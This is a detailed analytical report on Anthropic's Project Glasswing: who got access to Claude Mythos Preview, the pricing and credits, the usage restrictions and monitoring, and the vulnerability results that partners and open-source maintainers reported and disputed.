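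Two of the four banks soon confirmed this. Bloomberg Government's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, discussed the model with analysts on April 13. "We have the model," he said on the call, according to Sims and colleagues. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley told analysts the same week that his bank was "permissioned on Claude Mythos Preview". Neither remark mentions Glasswing. The evidence for the other two banks still comes from anonymous sources. One told Reuters that Bank of America had been in Glasswing since the start, and another that Citigroup was using the model for internal tests.

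Anthropic indirectly confirmed in its May report that JPMorganChase was not the only bank in the project when it described an incident at "one of our Glasswing partner banks". An attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to support a request for a $1.5 million transfer, and Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the payment. The bank was using the model for more than scanning code, the only purpose Anthropic had mentioned for the additional organizations.

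Banks don't fit easily into a group that Anthropic defined by the software its members build or maintain. Their presence suggests that Anthropic also considered how much damage an attack on an organization would do, or what US officials wanted. European banks seem to have had to wait. Several senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Reuters in April that they knew of no European financial institution with access.

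### Oracle and Mozilla

Oracle said it could use Mythos Preview, as well as OpenAI's most capable models through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's own restricted program. It did not explain how it got access to Mythos Preview. Oracle also told customers to install its database updates from April 2026 onward because they fixed vulnerabilities found with both companies' models. Anthropic's May report cites Oracle's faster patching alongside examples from Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, both founding members, but does not call Oracle a partner. The most likely explanation is that Oracle was one of the 40 or so organizations, since its databases hold records for many large companies and governments and are clearly the kind of software Anthropic had in mind.

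Mozilla also had access, but Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer for Firefox, attributed it to "our continued collaboration with Anthropic" in a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). That collaboration began before Glasswing. Anthropic sent Mozilla a batch of Firefox bugs in February, and Mozilla then built its own system for finding bugs using Claude Opus 4.6. When it got an early version of Mythos Preview, it only had to swap the model. Anthropic later listed Mozilla's results with those of external testers, including AISI and the security company XBOW, rather than with those of its partners.

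Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs found with the model. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people wrote or reviewed code for the effort.

Some of the bugs offered a way out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that Anthropic had left out of its own Firefox test, but only an attacker who had already taken over a web page's confined process by other means could use them. Mozilla does not normally build exploits to confirm its ratings. It rates a bug as high severity based on how the program crashes, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it. The figure of 180 therefore counts bugs that Mozilla thought worth fixing quickly, not working attacks. Mozilla's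 logs also contained many failed attempts to escape the sandbox by a method that human researchers had used before. Mozilla had blocked that method by changing the browser's design instead of fixing each case separately.

### How the founders' terms differed

Anthropic documented few differences between the founding members and the wider group. It named the founders in the announcement and wrote that they would use the model "as part of their defensive security work". For the others it mentioned only scanning, which is narrower. It published no rule limiting them to scanning, and the banks' experience suggests that there was none in practice.

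Both groups drew on the same pool of usage credits. Anthropic did not publish how it divided the credits, so it is unclear whether Cloudflare, for example, received as much as Cisco. In April Anthropic offered credits to "Project Glasswing and additional participants", which implied that the additional organizations were outside the project, but by May it was calling all of them partners.

### Routes for open-source maintainers

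A lot of widely used software depends on one person or a few volunteers, who were unlikely to receive an invitation meant for large organizations. In April, Anthropic told open-source maintainers who wanted access to apply through Claude for Open Source, a program for individuals.

Anthropic's *Thank you for everything you ship* describes a more modest offer from the program: six free months of the Claude Ultra subscription plan for successful applicants. It does not mention Mythos. Maintainers can qualify if, for example, at least 500 other repositories depend on their projects or their packages get at least 200,000 downloads a month. Those who don't meet these thresholds can still apply if they maintain something that other software "quietly depends on".

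Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* limit the program to 10,000 people and exclude companies and other legal entities. Anthropic selects applicants at its sole discretion, does not notify those it rejects, and allows no appeal. The current terms do not mention Mythos and give successful applicants no claim to a restricted model, though the program may have worked differently in April. It is unclear whether any maintainer got Mythos Preview through the program.

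The Linux Foundation offered another route to access through its Alpha-Omega project, which approached Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview but, after weeks of waiting, never received it. Someone who already had the model offered to scan curl and send him a report, and he eventually accepted.

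The report arrived on May 6 and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. Curl's security team agreed with one of them and rated it as low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", because other AI tools had led to more fixes in curl.

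This is weak evidence about the model's ability. Those other tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so fewer flaws remained, and Stenberg acknowledged that the model might do much better on other code. His experience is better evidence about access. Curl runs in practically every phone and car, yet Stenberg, its lead developer, could not use the model himself even with a signed contract.

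Anthropic also scanned open-source projects with Mythos Preview for several months before its May report and sent the findings to their maintainers. Projects can now sign up for repeated scans through Anthropic's OSS Scanner service. Curl joined at the end of October and received 45 vulnerability reports in one email on November 5. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report was backwards, since its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Maintainers can get help this way without having the model, but they have to sort through the results, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

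## What could members do with the model, and what did it cost?

Members of Project Glasswing could use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix security weaknesses. Anthropic covered much of that use during a trial period, which it called a research preview, by offering up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic announced these terms but did not publish the underlying contracts.

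### Permitted work

In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it expected members to concentrate on tasks such as these:

- Local vulnerability detection is the search for flaws in code that a member has on its own machines, as when Microsoft checks the source code of Windows.
- Black-box testing of binaries is the search for flaws in a finished program without the source code, by giving it unusual inputs and studying what it does.
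- Securing endpoints means finding and correcting weak settings and unsafe software on the laptops, phones and servers connected to a network.
- Penetration testing is a simulated attack on a working system, with the owner's permission, to learn how a real intruder could get in.

Members soon went beyond this list. Anthropic reported that by June many were also using the model to write patches and to check new code before releasing it. One bank had used it to stop a fraudulent payment. Anthropic, which evidently understood "defensive" broadly, recommended further uses, such as detecting attacks automatically and rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors.

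Anthropic stated the limits most firmly in the system card, where it wrote that it had offered the model "under terms that restrict its uses to cybersecurity" and later that it was providing it "for defensive cybersecurity purposes only". The second wording is narrower because cybersecurity also includes offensive work, such as building hacking tools for intelligence agencies. Under either wording, members could not use the model to draft contracts or write advertisements. Anthropic's Usage Policy, which lists prohibited uses of its models, also applied.

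The cloud companies described the restriction more loosely. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a technical page for customers, and Microsoft's *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026) both contain the phrase "access prioritized for defensive cybersecurity use cases". The phrase is about who got access. "Prioritized" could also mean that other uses were allowed if there was spare capacity, but the system card is a better guide to what members could do with the model.

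It is less clear whose software members could test. Anthropic wrote that the founding members would work on "their foundational systems" and the additional organizations on their own and open-source systems. Neither description clearly covers programs bought from other companies. This matters to a bank such as JPMorganChase, which depends on many such programs and usually cannot see their source code. When Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic studied other companies' closed-source programs, they worked offline and kept to the terms of each vendor's bug bounty, a standing offer to reward outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic did not publicly say whether members had to do the same.

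### Why defensive work includes attacks

Software makers attack their own products to confirm flaws and test fixes. A search of a large program can produce hundreds of suspected flaws, more than a team can fix quickly, and a working exploit shows which of them an intruder could use. Once the team has written a patch, it can run the exploit again to check that the patch works.

Only the owner's permission and the purpose make such an attack defensive. Anthropic took account of this in how it monitored members. Its classifiers looked for three kinds of activity, which Anthropic defined by how often they have an innocent explanation:

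| Category | Innocent use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Very rare | Developing computer worms |
| High-risk dual use | Some, but attackers could do significant harm | Developing exploits |
| Dual use | Frequent | Detecting vulnerabilities |

The classifiers monitored members' use of the model without blocking it, so a security team could usually get an exploit by asking for one, although Cloudflare found that the model itself sometimes refused. Even a request for a worm, which would have broken the rules, would probably have triggered only an alert.

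This arrangement relied heavily on trust. An exploit that Microsoft makes to test Windows works just as well on a customer's unpatched computer, so even exploits that members collect for good reasons are worth stealing. Anthropic did not publish rules on how members had to store these exploits or when they had to delete them.

### How members reached the model

Members could connect their own software directly to Anthropic through the Claude API, or use the model through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. A company that already kept its code with one of these providers could use the model there without setting up a separate system.

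AWS and Google Cloud gave access only to selected customers. AWS (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, described an "initial allow-list of organizations", which its staff would contact. Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Mythos Preview*, announced a private preview for "a select group of Google Cloud customers". Google has since renamed Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

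AWS described the cautious release as a joint decision with Anthropic, and wrote that they were giving priority to open-source maintainers and companies critical to the internet. The cloud providers may therefore have had some influence over who got access. Microsoft, however, wrote in its documentation that Anthropic alone grants access to Mythos models. That page also covers Mythos 5, so it dates from June or later, and the arrangement may have differed in April.

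According to AWS, the model ran on Bedrock only in the northern Virginia region, and customers could not reserve capacity in advance. The model could take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for a medium-sized program but far too little for an operating system, so members had to divide large searches into smaller ones. Anthropic and its partners built tools for this. Anthropic said in May that one organizes a search in stages, much as Cloudflare's system did, and another identifies the parts of a program that attackers are most likely to target. Anthropic then offered the same tools to other customers' security teams on request, for use with its public models.

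### Credits and prices

Anthropic charges members $25 per million tokens the model reads (input) and $125 per million tokens it writes (output). If Mythos Preview reads 200 million tokens and writes 20 million while searching a program, the reading costs $5,000 and the writing costs $2,500, for a total of $7,500. The model can read this much even if the program is fairly small, because many copies may work on the same code and each rereads its earlier work at every step.

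At the same prices, $100 million would pay for 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. An equal split among 50 organizations would give each about $2 million, but the actual split is unpublished.

| Budget | If spent only on input | If spent only on output | Searches like the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 300 million tokens | 60 million tokens | 1 |
| $2 million | 80 billion tokens | 16 billion tokens | About 267 |
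| $100 million | 4 trillion tokens | 800 billion tokens | About 13,300 |

Anthropic's own searches suggest that $2 million could pay for a lot of searching. Carlini and colleagues reported that several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. The search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so $2 million would pay for at least a hundred like it. The single run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but a member also has to pay for the runs that fail. The researchers warned against treating $50 as the price of such a discovery, because no one could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

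Large companies with a lot of code spent much more. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Palo Alto Networks, told The Information that the company "very quickly" used more than $1 million worth of tokens (*Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*, quoted by Parekh in *AI*). He also said the model had found more than two dozen critical vulnerabilities in about three weeks, roughly five times as many as the company usually finds. If both figures refer to the same work, each critical vulnerability cost roughly $40,000. Another tester, whom The Information did not name, said even a couple of weeks of use could cost millions.

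Palo Alto Networks did not have to pay, because Anthropic was subsidizing early testers. But if it used $1 million in three weeks, an equal share of the credits would have lasted only about six weeks. Heavy users must have received more than the average, slowed down or started paying, but there is no public record of which. Anthropic said only that the credits would cover "substantial usage" during the preview, and at launch it gave no end date for the preview. It committed "up to" $100 million, so it may have given away less. The credits probably also cost Anthropic less than their face value, since its prices presumably include a profit margin.

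The price mattered more for organizations that would have to pay it themselves. Digital Today, summarizing The Information's story, warned that companies without large budgets might struggle to use Mythos even if they had access. It cited a statement by Anthropic that Mythos would cost about six times as much per token as Opus, Anthropic's best public model at the time. LLM Reference, a site that compares AI models, lists the next model, Mythos 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. The $7,500 search would cost $3,000 at those prices.

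### The $4 million in donations

Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organizations. Unlike credits, which cover only use of the model, cash can pay people to read bug reports, write patches and run the servers that distribute them. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega, which gives security grants to open-source projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that coordinates work on open-source security. The other $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

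The Apache money was for general support. The Apache Software Foundation (2026) announced that the donation would help pay for build systems, security processes, project services and community support. The announcement did not mention Glasswing, Mythos Preview or any sum set aside for fixing flaws that the model found.

The $2.5 million may not have been new money. On March 17, three weeks before the launch, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from a group of technology companies that included Anthropic, also to be managed by Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* lists five donors: Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft with its subsidiary GitHub, and OpenAI. An equal split would be $2.5 million each, and AWS confirmed that it gave that amount, so Anthropic probably did too. In April, Anthropic listed the same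 sum as already donated, but neither it nor the Linux Foundation made clear then whether this was a second gift. If it was the same gift, Glasswing brought open-source groups only $1.5 million in additional cash.

Even the full $4 million is only $1 for every $25 in credits. The gap matters less for most of the named members, which are large companies that can pay their own engineers to fix what the model finds. Volunteer maintainers lack that money and were already struggling with AI-generated bug reports before the launch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in the March announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve this problem and that maintainers needed help sorting the reports. In May, Anthropic said it had partnered with Alpha-Omega to support this kind of help.

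Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, expected access as well as money. He wrote in *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026) that the project "is designed to ensure that maintainers get access to these tools for free". Anthropic's published terms offered maintainers a way to apply for access and gave participants credits during the preview, but did not offer free access afterwards. At least one prominent maintainer, Daniel Stenberg of curl, never got to use the model himself.

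### What members and Anthropic promised

The only duty Anthropic published for members in return for access was to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". This was a weak obligation, since a member could decide that its lawyers, its customers or an unpatched flaw prevented it from sharing. Anthropic did not announce any requirement for members to publish their findings, fix flaws by a deadline or report how they had spent their credits, and confidentiality terms limited what they could tell outsiders.

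Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, by July 6, on what it had learned and on the fixes and improvements it could disclose. This was the only promise about the project as a whole that had a deadline.

Anthropic also said it would work with leading security organizations on practical recommendations. These might cover how to disclose flaws, deliver updates, protect open-source software and the programs built on it, and design safer software from the start. They might also cover standards for regulated industries and ways to automate the sorting and patching of bugs. Anthropic did not set a deadline or name the organizations.

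Anthropic was even more tentative about an independent body. It wrote that a third-party organization bringing together companies and public agencies "might be the ideal home" for such work in the medium term, but it did not commit to creating one or handing over control.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic made two narrower commitments about their own findings. They promised to publish the documents behind their cryptographic hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the affected party, and outsiders can use the hashes to check whether they did. They also promised to announce in advance any change to their practice of having people check bug reports before sending them out.

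### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic has not released the contracts that members signed, and its public terms suggest that this is deliberate. Under the version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* available in November 2026, customers in trusted-access programs see any additional terms before they get access and must accept them to take part.

The closest public comparison is Anthropic's standard contract for customers who use Claude through Bedrock, which AWS reproduces in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. That version dates from August 2025, before Glasswing, and Anthropic may have changed any part of it for members. It still helps show which issues a Glasswing contract would have to cover.

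Under Anthropic's standard contract, customers own what the model produces and can use Claude in the products they sell, but they cannot use it to build a competing product or train a competing AI model. If the same rules applied in Glasswing, CrowdStrike could have used a finding to improve Falcon, and Google could have used one to fix Chrome but could not have used the model's answers to train Gemini. The ban on competing products is harder to apply to a security company that wants to build its own tool for finding vulnerabilities, since Anthropic sells one too. Anthropic has not said publicly what limits it set for members.

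Anthropic disclosed that it monitored members, but not who reviewed the alerts, how long it kept the data or whether it monitored use through cloud services in the same way. Its November terms let it designate models as "Covered Models", which means it may keep and review everything customers send to and receive from them, even if it had earlier agreed not to keep a customer's data. This also applies to customers who use the models through a cloud service. If Anthropic had similar rights over Mythos Preview, it could check whether members were following the rules, but it would also hold details of unpatched flaws in many of the world's most important systems.

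The penalties for misuse are also unclear. The standard contract allows Anthropic to suspend a customer that breaks the Usage Policy, to demand information about how the customer is using the model, and to end the contract if the customer does not correct a serious breach within 30 days. A company that used Mythos Preview to break into a rival's network could also face prosecution, regardless of its contract. But Anthropic did not say whether a member would lose access after a first violation, whether it would tell the victim, or whether members could appeal.

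It is also unclear who would pay if the model damaged a member's systems during a test. In the November terms, Anthropic offers preview services "as-is" and limits its liability for them to $1,000 or the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is less. A member that had used only free credits would have paid no fees, so under those terms it could probably recover nothing.

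## What did the founding members say at launch, and what did they later report?

Eight of the eleven outside founding members supplied statements for Anthropic's launch page. Apple, Broadcom and Nvidia did not. Four of the eight wrote that they had already tested Claude Mythos Preview, but none said how many flaws it had found. Palo Alto Networks published a detailed count five weeks later, and a security blog soon challenged it.

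### The launch statements

An anonymous wiki's summary of Anthropic's launch page names the eight speakers and lists Apple, Broadcom and Nvidia as giving no quote. The wiki misdates the launch by five weeks, but the part of its speaker list that can be checked is accurate. *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026) reproduced six of the statements in full, with the same speakers.

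| Founding member | Speaker | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amy Herzog, head of information security | The model was "already helping us strengthen our code" | Test |
| Microsoft | Igor Tsyganskiy, head of information security | It showed "substantial improvements compared to previous models" on Microsoft's own benchmark | Test |
| Palo Alto Networks | Lee Klarich, head of products and technology | It found flaws that earlier models had missed, and "more attacks, faster attacks" would follow | Test and urgency |
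| Cisco | Anthony Grieco, head of security and trust | Cisco could find and fix flaws faster than ever, and "there is no going back" | Test and urgency |
| CrowdStrike | Elia Zaitsev, head of technology | Exploiting a new flaw "once took months" and now took minutes | Urgency |
| Linux Foundation | Jim Zemlin, chief executive | AI could become "a trusted sidekick for every maintainer" | Support |
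| Google | Heather Adkins, head of security engineering | Google would offer the model through its Vertex AI service | Support |
| JPMorganChase | Pat Opet, head of information security | The project mattered to the security of the financial system | Support |

Microsoft was the only founder to name a test, CTI-REALM, though Tsyganskiy did not give a score. The benchmark measures how well an AI agent can read reports about attackers' methods and write rules to detect them. A good result suggests that Mythos Preview could help a company notice an intrusion, but it is little evidence for Anthropic's main claim, that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in code.

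AWS's test was closer to that claim. In AWS's launch-day post, *Building AI defenses at scale*, Herzog wrote that the company ran the model on critical code that already had continuous AI-powered security reviews. The model still found "additional opportunities to strengthen our code", and it needed less guidance from engineers than earlier models did. This was a harder test than a scan of neglected software, because the earlier reviews should already have caught the easy flaws. But Herzog didn't say how many opportunities there were or how severe the problems were, and these could be anything from serious vulnerabilities to missing precautions.

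Cisco made a bigger claim but gave less detail. In his statement, Grieco wrote that Cisco could now fix flaws "at a pace and scale previously impossible". In a separate Cisco post, he said the company had been testing its products and infrastructure with several advanced AI tools, including Mythos Preview, and called the results "illuminating". He did not describe the results or say how much of the improvement came from Mythos Preview.

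CrowdStrike's Zaitsev gave no data for his claim about minutes, but later figures support the trend he described. *The Summer I Turned Pretty*, Cembalest's summer 2026 webcast for JPMorgan clients, included a chart of the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first use in an attack. That time had fallen from about 30 days in 2020 to almost zero. Most of the fall must have come before Mythos Preview existed, so the chart gives defenders a reason to hurry but doesn't show what the model changed.

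Google's threat researchers reported on May 11 that an attacker had used AI to develop a working exploit for a zero-day vulnerability, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The three statements of support contained no test results. In his launch post, Zemlin wrote that Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux kernel developer, had been skeptical of AI-written patches but had recently told him that some were "pretty good". That remark was about AI tools in general. Google's launch-day post, by Gerstenhaber, did not mention any trial on Google's own software.

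Two founders also called for wider access than Glasswing provided. Klarich wrote that such models needed to be with "open source owners and defenders everywhere", and Zemlin warned against leaving the best security tools to organizations with the most money and staff.

Little can be concluded from the silence of Apple, Broadcom and Nvidia. Anthropic wrote that "many" of its partners had been using the model for several weeks, so some may have barely started.

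### The first results, May 22

On May 22, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. After one month, most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

The total is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not say who rated the severity of these flaws or by what standard. Software makers usually rate flaws in their own products, and their rules differ. Mozilla, for example, does not require a working exploit for a high rating. The 10,000 may therefore combine ratings from dozens of different standards. Anthropic also did not report how many of these flaws outsiders had confirmed or how many the partners had fixed. It gave separate counts for only a few organizations, such as Cloudflare.

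Anthropic credited the 10,000 to "we and our approximately 50 partners" in one sentence and to the partners alone in another, so even the scope of the figure is slightly unclear. The second is more likely to be right, because later in the report Anthropic described the flaws from its own scan of open-source software as additional to those it had found for partners.

The results of the open-source scan are much better documented. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 projects, and the model made the first estimate of how severe each flaw it found was. One of six independent security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, then tried to reproduce the flaw and rated its severity again.

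| Stage of the open-source scan, by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities of all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by reviewers, out of the 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Anthropic used these rates to estimate that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities (62.4% of the 6,202 reports). The estimate assumes that the 4,450 unchecked reports were about as accurate as the checked ones. Anthropic did not explain how it chose which reports to check first. If it began with the most convincing, the true number would be lower.

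The same 62.4% rate may not apply to the partners' 10,000, because it describes what the model reported before anyone had reviewed it. Cloudflare filtered its results, and other partners may have discarded many false or exaggerated reports before giving Anthropic their totals.

One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and was more worrying than the three Anthropic had highlighted at launch. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that let an attacker forge the digital certificates that browsers and other programs use to check a website's identity. A fake bank or email site would have looked genuine. The maintainers had fixed the flaw by the time Anthropic described it.

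Maintainers had patched only about 14% (75) of the other serious bugs that Anthropic had reported to them, and 65 of the patched bugs also had a public advisory. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities, so the delay at that stage came as much from checking and reporting the flaws as from the maintainers. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports, and Anthropic had sent them 1,129, of which the model rated 175 as high or critical.

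Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches: many maintainers were still within the usual 90-day period, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the scan was adding work to an already overloaded system. It also wrote that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs already patched, so it would rise as maintainers finished the slower ones.

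Companies fixing their own code moved faster than volunteers fixing open-source projects. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not give their severity, so the number is not directly comparable with the 75 patched in open-source projects. Still, it suggests that Microsoft and Cisco may also have patched their own products faster than the volunteers did.

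### Palo Alto Networks' figures

Palo Alto Networks reported its own results in much more detail than the other founders did. On May 13, Klarich (2026) wrote in *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* that the company had completed a first full scan of more than 130 products. That day it published 26 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), which covered 75 separate issues because one entry can include several related flaws. Klarich wrote that the company published fewer than five CVEs in a normal month.

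The company had already fixed the important flaws in the services it runs for customers and had patches ready for products that customers run themselves. Klarich said nobody was exploiting any of the flaws.

Palo Alto Networks used Mythos Preview alongside Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, and OpenAI's restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, so not all the credit belongs to Mythos Preview. Klarich reported that different models found different flaws and recommended using several, but he did not say how many flaws each model had found. He also attributed only "the majority" of the findings to AI, which, taken literally, could mean as few as 38 of the 75 issues.

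In an interview for Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities*, Klarich said that about 30% of the models' reports were false alarms, though the rate varied widely with the information researchers supplied. In internal tests, the models produced working exploits more than 70% of the time. Klarich was most impressed by their ability to combine flaws. In several cases, flaws that the company might not have disclosed individually combined to form a high-severity vulnerability. Cloudflare reported the same strength.

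These results depended on a lot of human work. Klarich said the company had spent "a tremendous amount of time" building a harness, the software that connects a model to the code, gives it context and information about threats, and limits what it may do. An organization with access to Mythos Preview but no similar harness might have found far less.

Axios put the company's usual monthly total at 5 to 10 vulnerabilities, while Klarich's figure was fewer than five CVEs. These can both be right if a typical CVE covers about two vulnerabilities. In that case, the May batch had more than five times the usual number of CVEs and more than seven times the usual number of vulnerabilities.

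Neither multiple is a good guide to what the company should expect every month. The May batch came from the first scan of a whole range of products, some of which must have contained flaws for years. Once the company fixes these, later scans should find fewer, unless better models or harnesses find flaws the first scan missed. Klarich wrote that the company was already scanning everything again.

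How long the testing took is also uncertain. Klarich wrote in May that it began on April 7, but in his launch statement that day he described using the model "over the past few weeks". The company therefore probably had access to Mythos Preview for well over five weeks before it published the results.

### The challenge from the company's own advisories

The security blog flyingpenguin compared Klarich's post with Palo Alto Networks' security advisory feed. It found 23 CVEs for May 13, not 26, and a bulletin passing on fixes from Chromium, which the company's browser is built on.

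The blog's count of 28 CVE numbers in the batch, from 0238 to 0265, is correct. Five of those numbers led to missing pages. The three CVEs that Klarich counted but that were not in the feed could be among those five, for instance if another company was affected and needed more time to prepare a fix. The blog raised this explanation but could not confirm it.

It also found a problem with Klarich's exclusions. He wrote that the count left out flaws in products from CyberArk, a company Palo Alto Networks had acquired, but three of the 23 CVEs were for Trust Protection Foundation, a product line that had come with CyberArk. Without them, the total falls to 20. Even that count, the lowest, is more than four times the usual number.

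The severity ratings cast more doubt on the company's account. Palo Alto Networks rated three of the 23 CVEs as high, 19 as medium, one as low and none as critical. Sam Rubin, the company's senior vice president, had spoken of more than two dozen critical vulnerabilities. That matches the 26 CVEs, so he was probably describing the same batch. If so, he overstated their severity by his own company's ratings, and the estimate of about $40,000 per critical vulnerability is really the cost per CVE.

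All three high-severity flaws were in the operating system of the company's firewalls, and an attacker could exploit them without an account. Two could let the attacker run code on the firewall, and the third could let the attacker bypass the login. Many of the other flaws were harder to exploit. Three required an administrator's account, two required access to the victim's computer, and three required the attacker to intercept traffic between two machines.

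The blog also argued that the batch was nothing new, because conventional code-checking tools have found flaws of these types for more than twenty years. This objection is weaker, because a tool that finds some buffer overflows will not find all of them, and these flaws had survived whatever checks the company ran before. A fair comparison would run the older tools and the new models on the same code. Palo Alto Networks has not published such a comparison, so its claim that earlier models had missed such flaws "entirely" also rests on its word.

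On May 5, eight days before Klarich's post, Palo Alto Networks disclosed CVE-2026-0300, a critical flaw in a login page on its firewalls that gave anyone who could reach the page complete control of the device. Attackers, probably working for a state, first tried to use it on April 9, two days after the Glasswing launch, and succeeded about a week later. The patch came out on May 13, the same day as the 26 CVEs. Klarich's statement that none of the new flaws was under attack was true only because the company had disclosed this one separately.

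The AI scan may have missed the flaw, as the blog concluded. The models may also not have reached that part of the code by early April, or may have reported the flaw too late for the company to fix it. Although the company had been using Mythos Preview for weeks, attackers got to its most dangerous known flaw first.

According to flyingpenguin, Palo Alto Networks estimated in April that attackers would catch up in six to eighteen months. In May, Klarich put it at three to five months. He wrote that further tests had shown the models to be even better than he had thought, but he did not explain how he reached either estimate. His post also recommended several of the company's own products, which is a reason to want the calculation behind the forecast, though not evidence that the forecast is wrong.

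### What the other founders published

**Microsoft** announced on May 12 that it had found 16 new vulnerabilities in its networking and login software, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Four were critical flaws that could let an attacker run code remotely. The vulnerabilities were more serious than those Palo Alto Networks reported, but it is not clear that Mythos Preview helped find them. Microsoft had built a system called MDASH that directs several AI models at once, and it described those models as generally available, which Mythos Preview was not. The anonymous wiki speculates, without giving evidence, that Microsoft used Mythos Preview but was not free to mention it.

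The wiki's benchmark figures suggest that Microsoft's results may also be explained by a good harness. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find vulnerabilities in real software, MDASH scored 88.45%, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview on its own. If Microsoft did use only public models, the harness made up for a weaker model, at least on this test. That would also fit Klarich's experience.

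By May 22, **Cisco** had published its Foundry Security Spec, a design that other organizations can follow to build an AI testing system like Cisco's. *Shields up*, a later Cisco paper for customers, describes what the company has learned from these models and recommends defenses. Grieco's launch claim about pace and scale didn't include a number. A count of the flaws Cisco found or fixed would be the obvious way to support it.

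**JPMorganChase** mostly discussed how hard patching is. In Cembalest's webcast, Opet said that companies have spent years building tools to find flaws but have far fewer tools to fix them. A bank has to test every update before installing it, because an update that breaks a payment system can do as much harm as an attack.

Opet expected the surge in discoveries to make this worse for owners of old equipment. Vendors with too many flaws to fix will start with the current versions of their products, and some older devices may never get a patch. Businesses that had planned to keep their routers and servers for a few more years might have to replace them. This limits what Glasswing can do, since even a perfect search by the vendor does not protect a customer whose device no longer receives updates.

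The bank's published advice suggests that companies without Mythos Preview could still do a lot to protect themselves. JPMorganChase's *Fortifying the enterprise* describes the latest public models as "very effective at finding and fixing issues" in a company's own code. It recommends starting with flaws that attackers can reach or are already using, and blocking attacks at the edge of the network while working on a fix. The bank's chief executive spoke in more alarming terms, as FStech reported in July in *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’*.

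AWS and CrowdStrike described their work with Mythos Preview at launch without giving a count of flaws. Apple, Broadcom and Nvidia gave no statement in April and do not appear in the examples in Anthropic's May report.

Some of this reticence was unavoidable, because Anthropic's confidentiality terms were stricter until May and a company that describes an unpatched flaw in its own product puts its customers at risk. But a company could still publish a total once its patches were out, as Palo Alto Networks did in May. At the beginning of December, nearly eight months into the project, that post still appears to be the most detailed set of results any founder has published.

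### The open-source count by November

Anthropic has continued to publish figures for its open-source scan in a public ledger of the flaws it has found. VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities and their use in attacks, has followed these figures closely. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had left the ledger unchanged from May 22 until early September. He published another count in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

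| VulnCheck's count | September 8 | November 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

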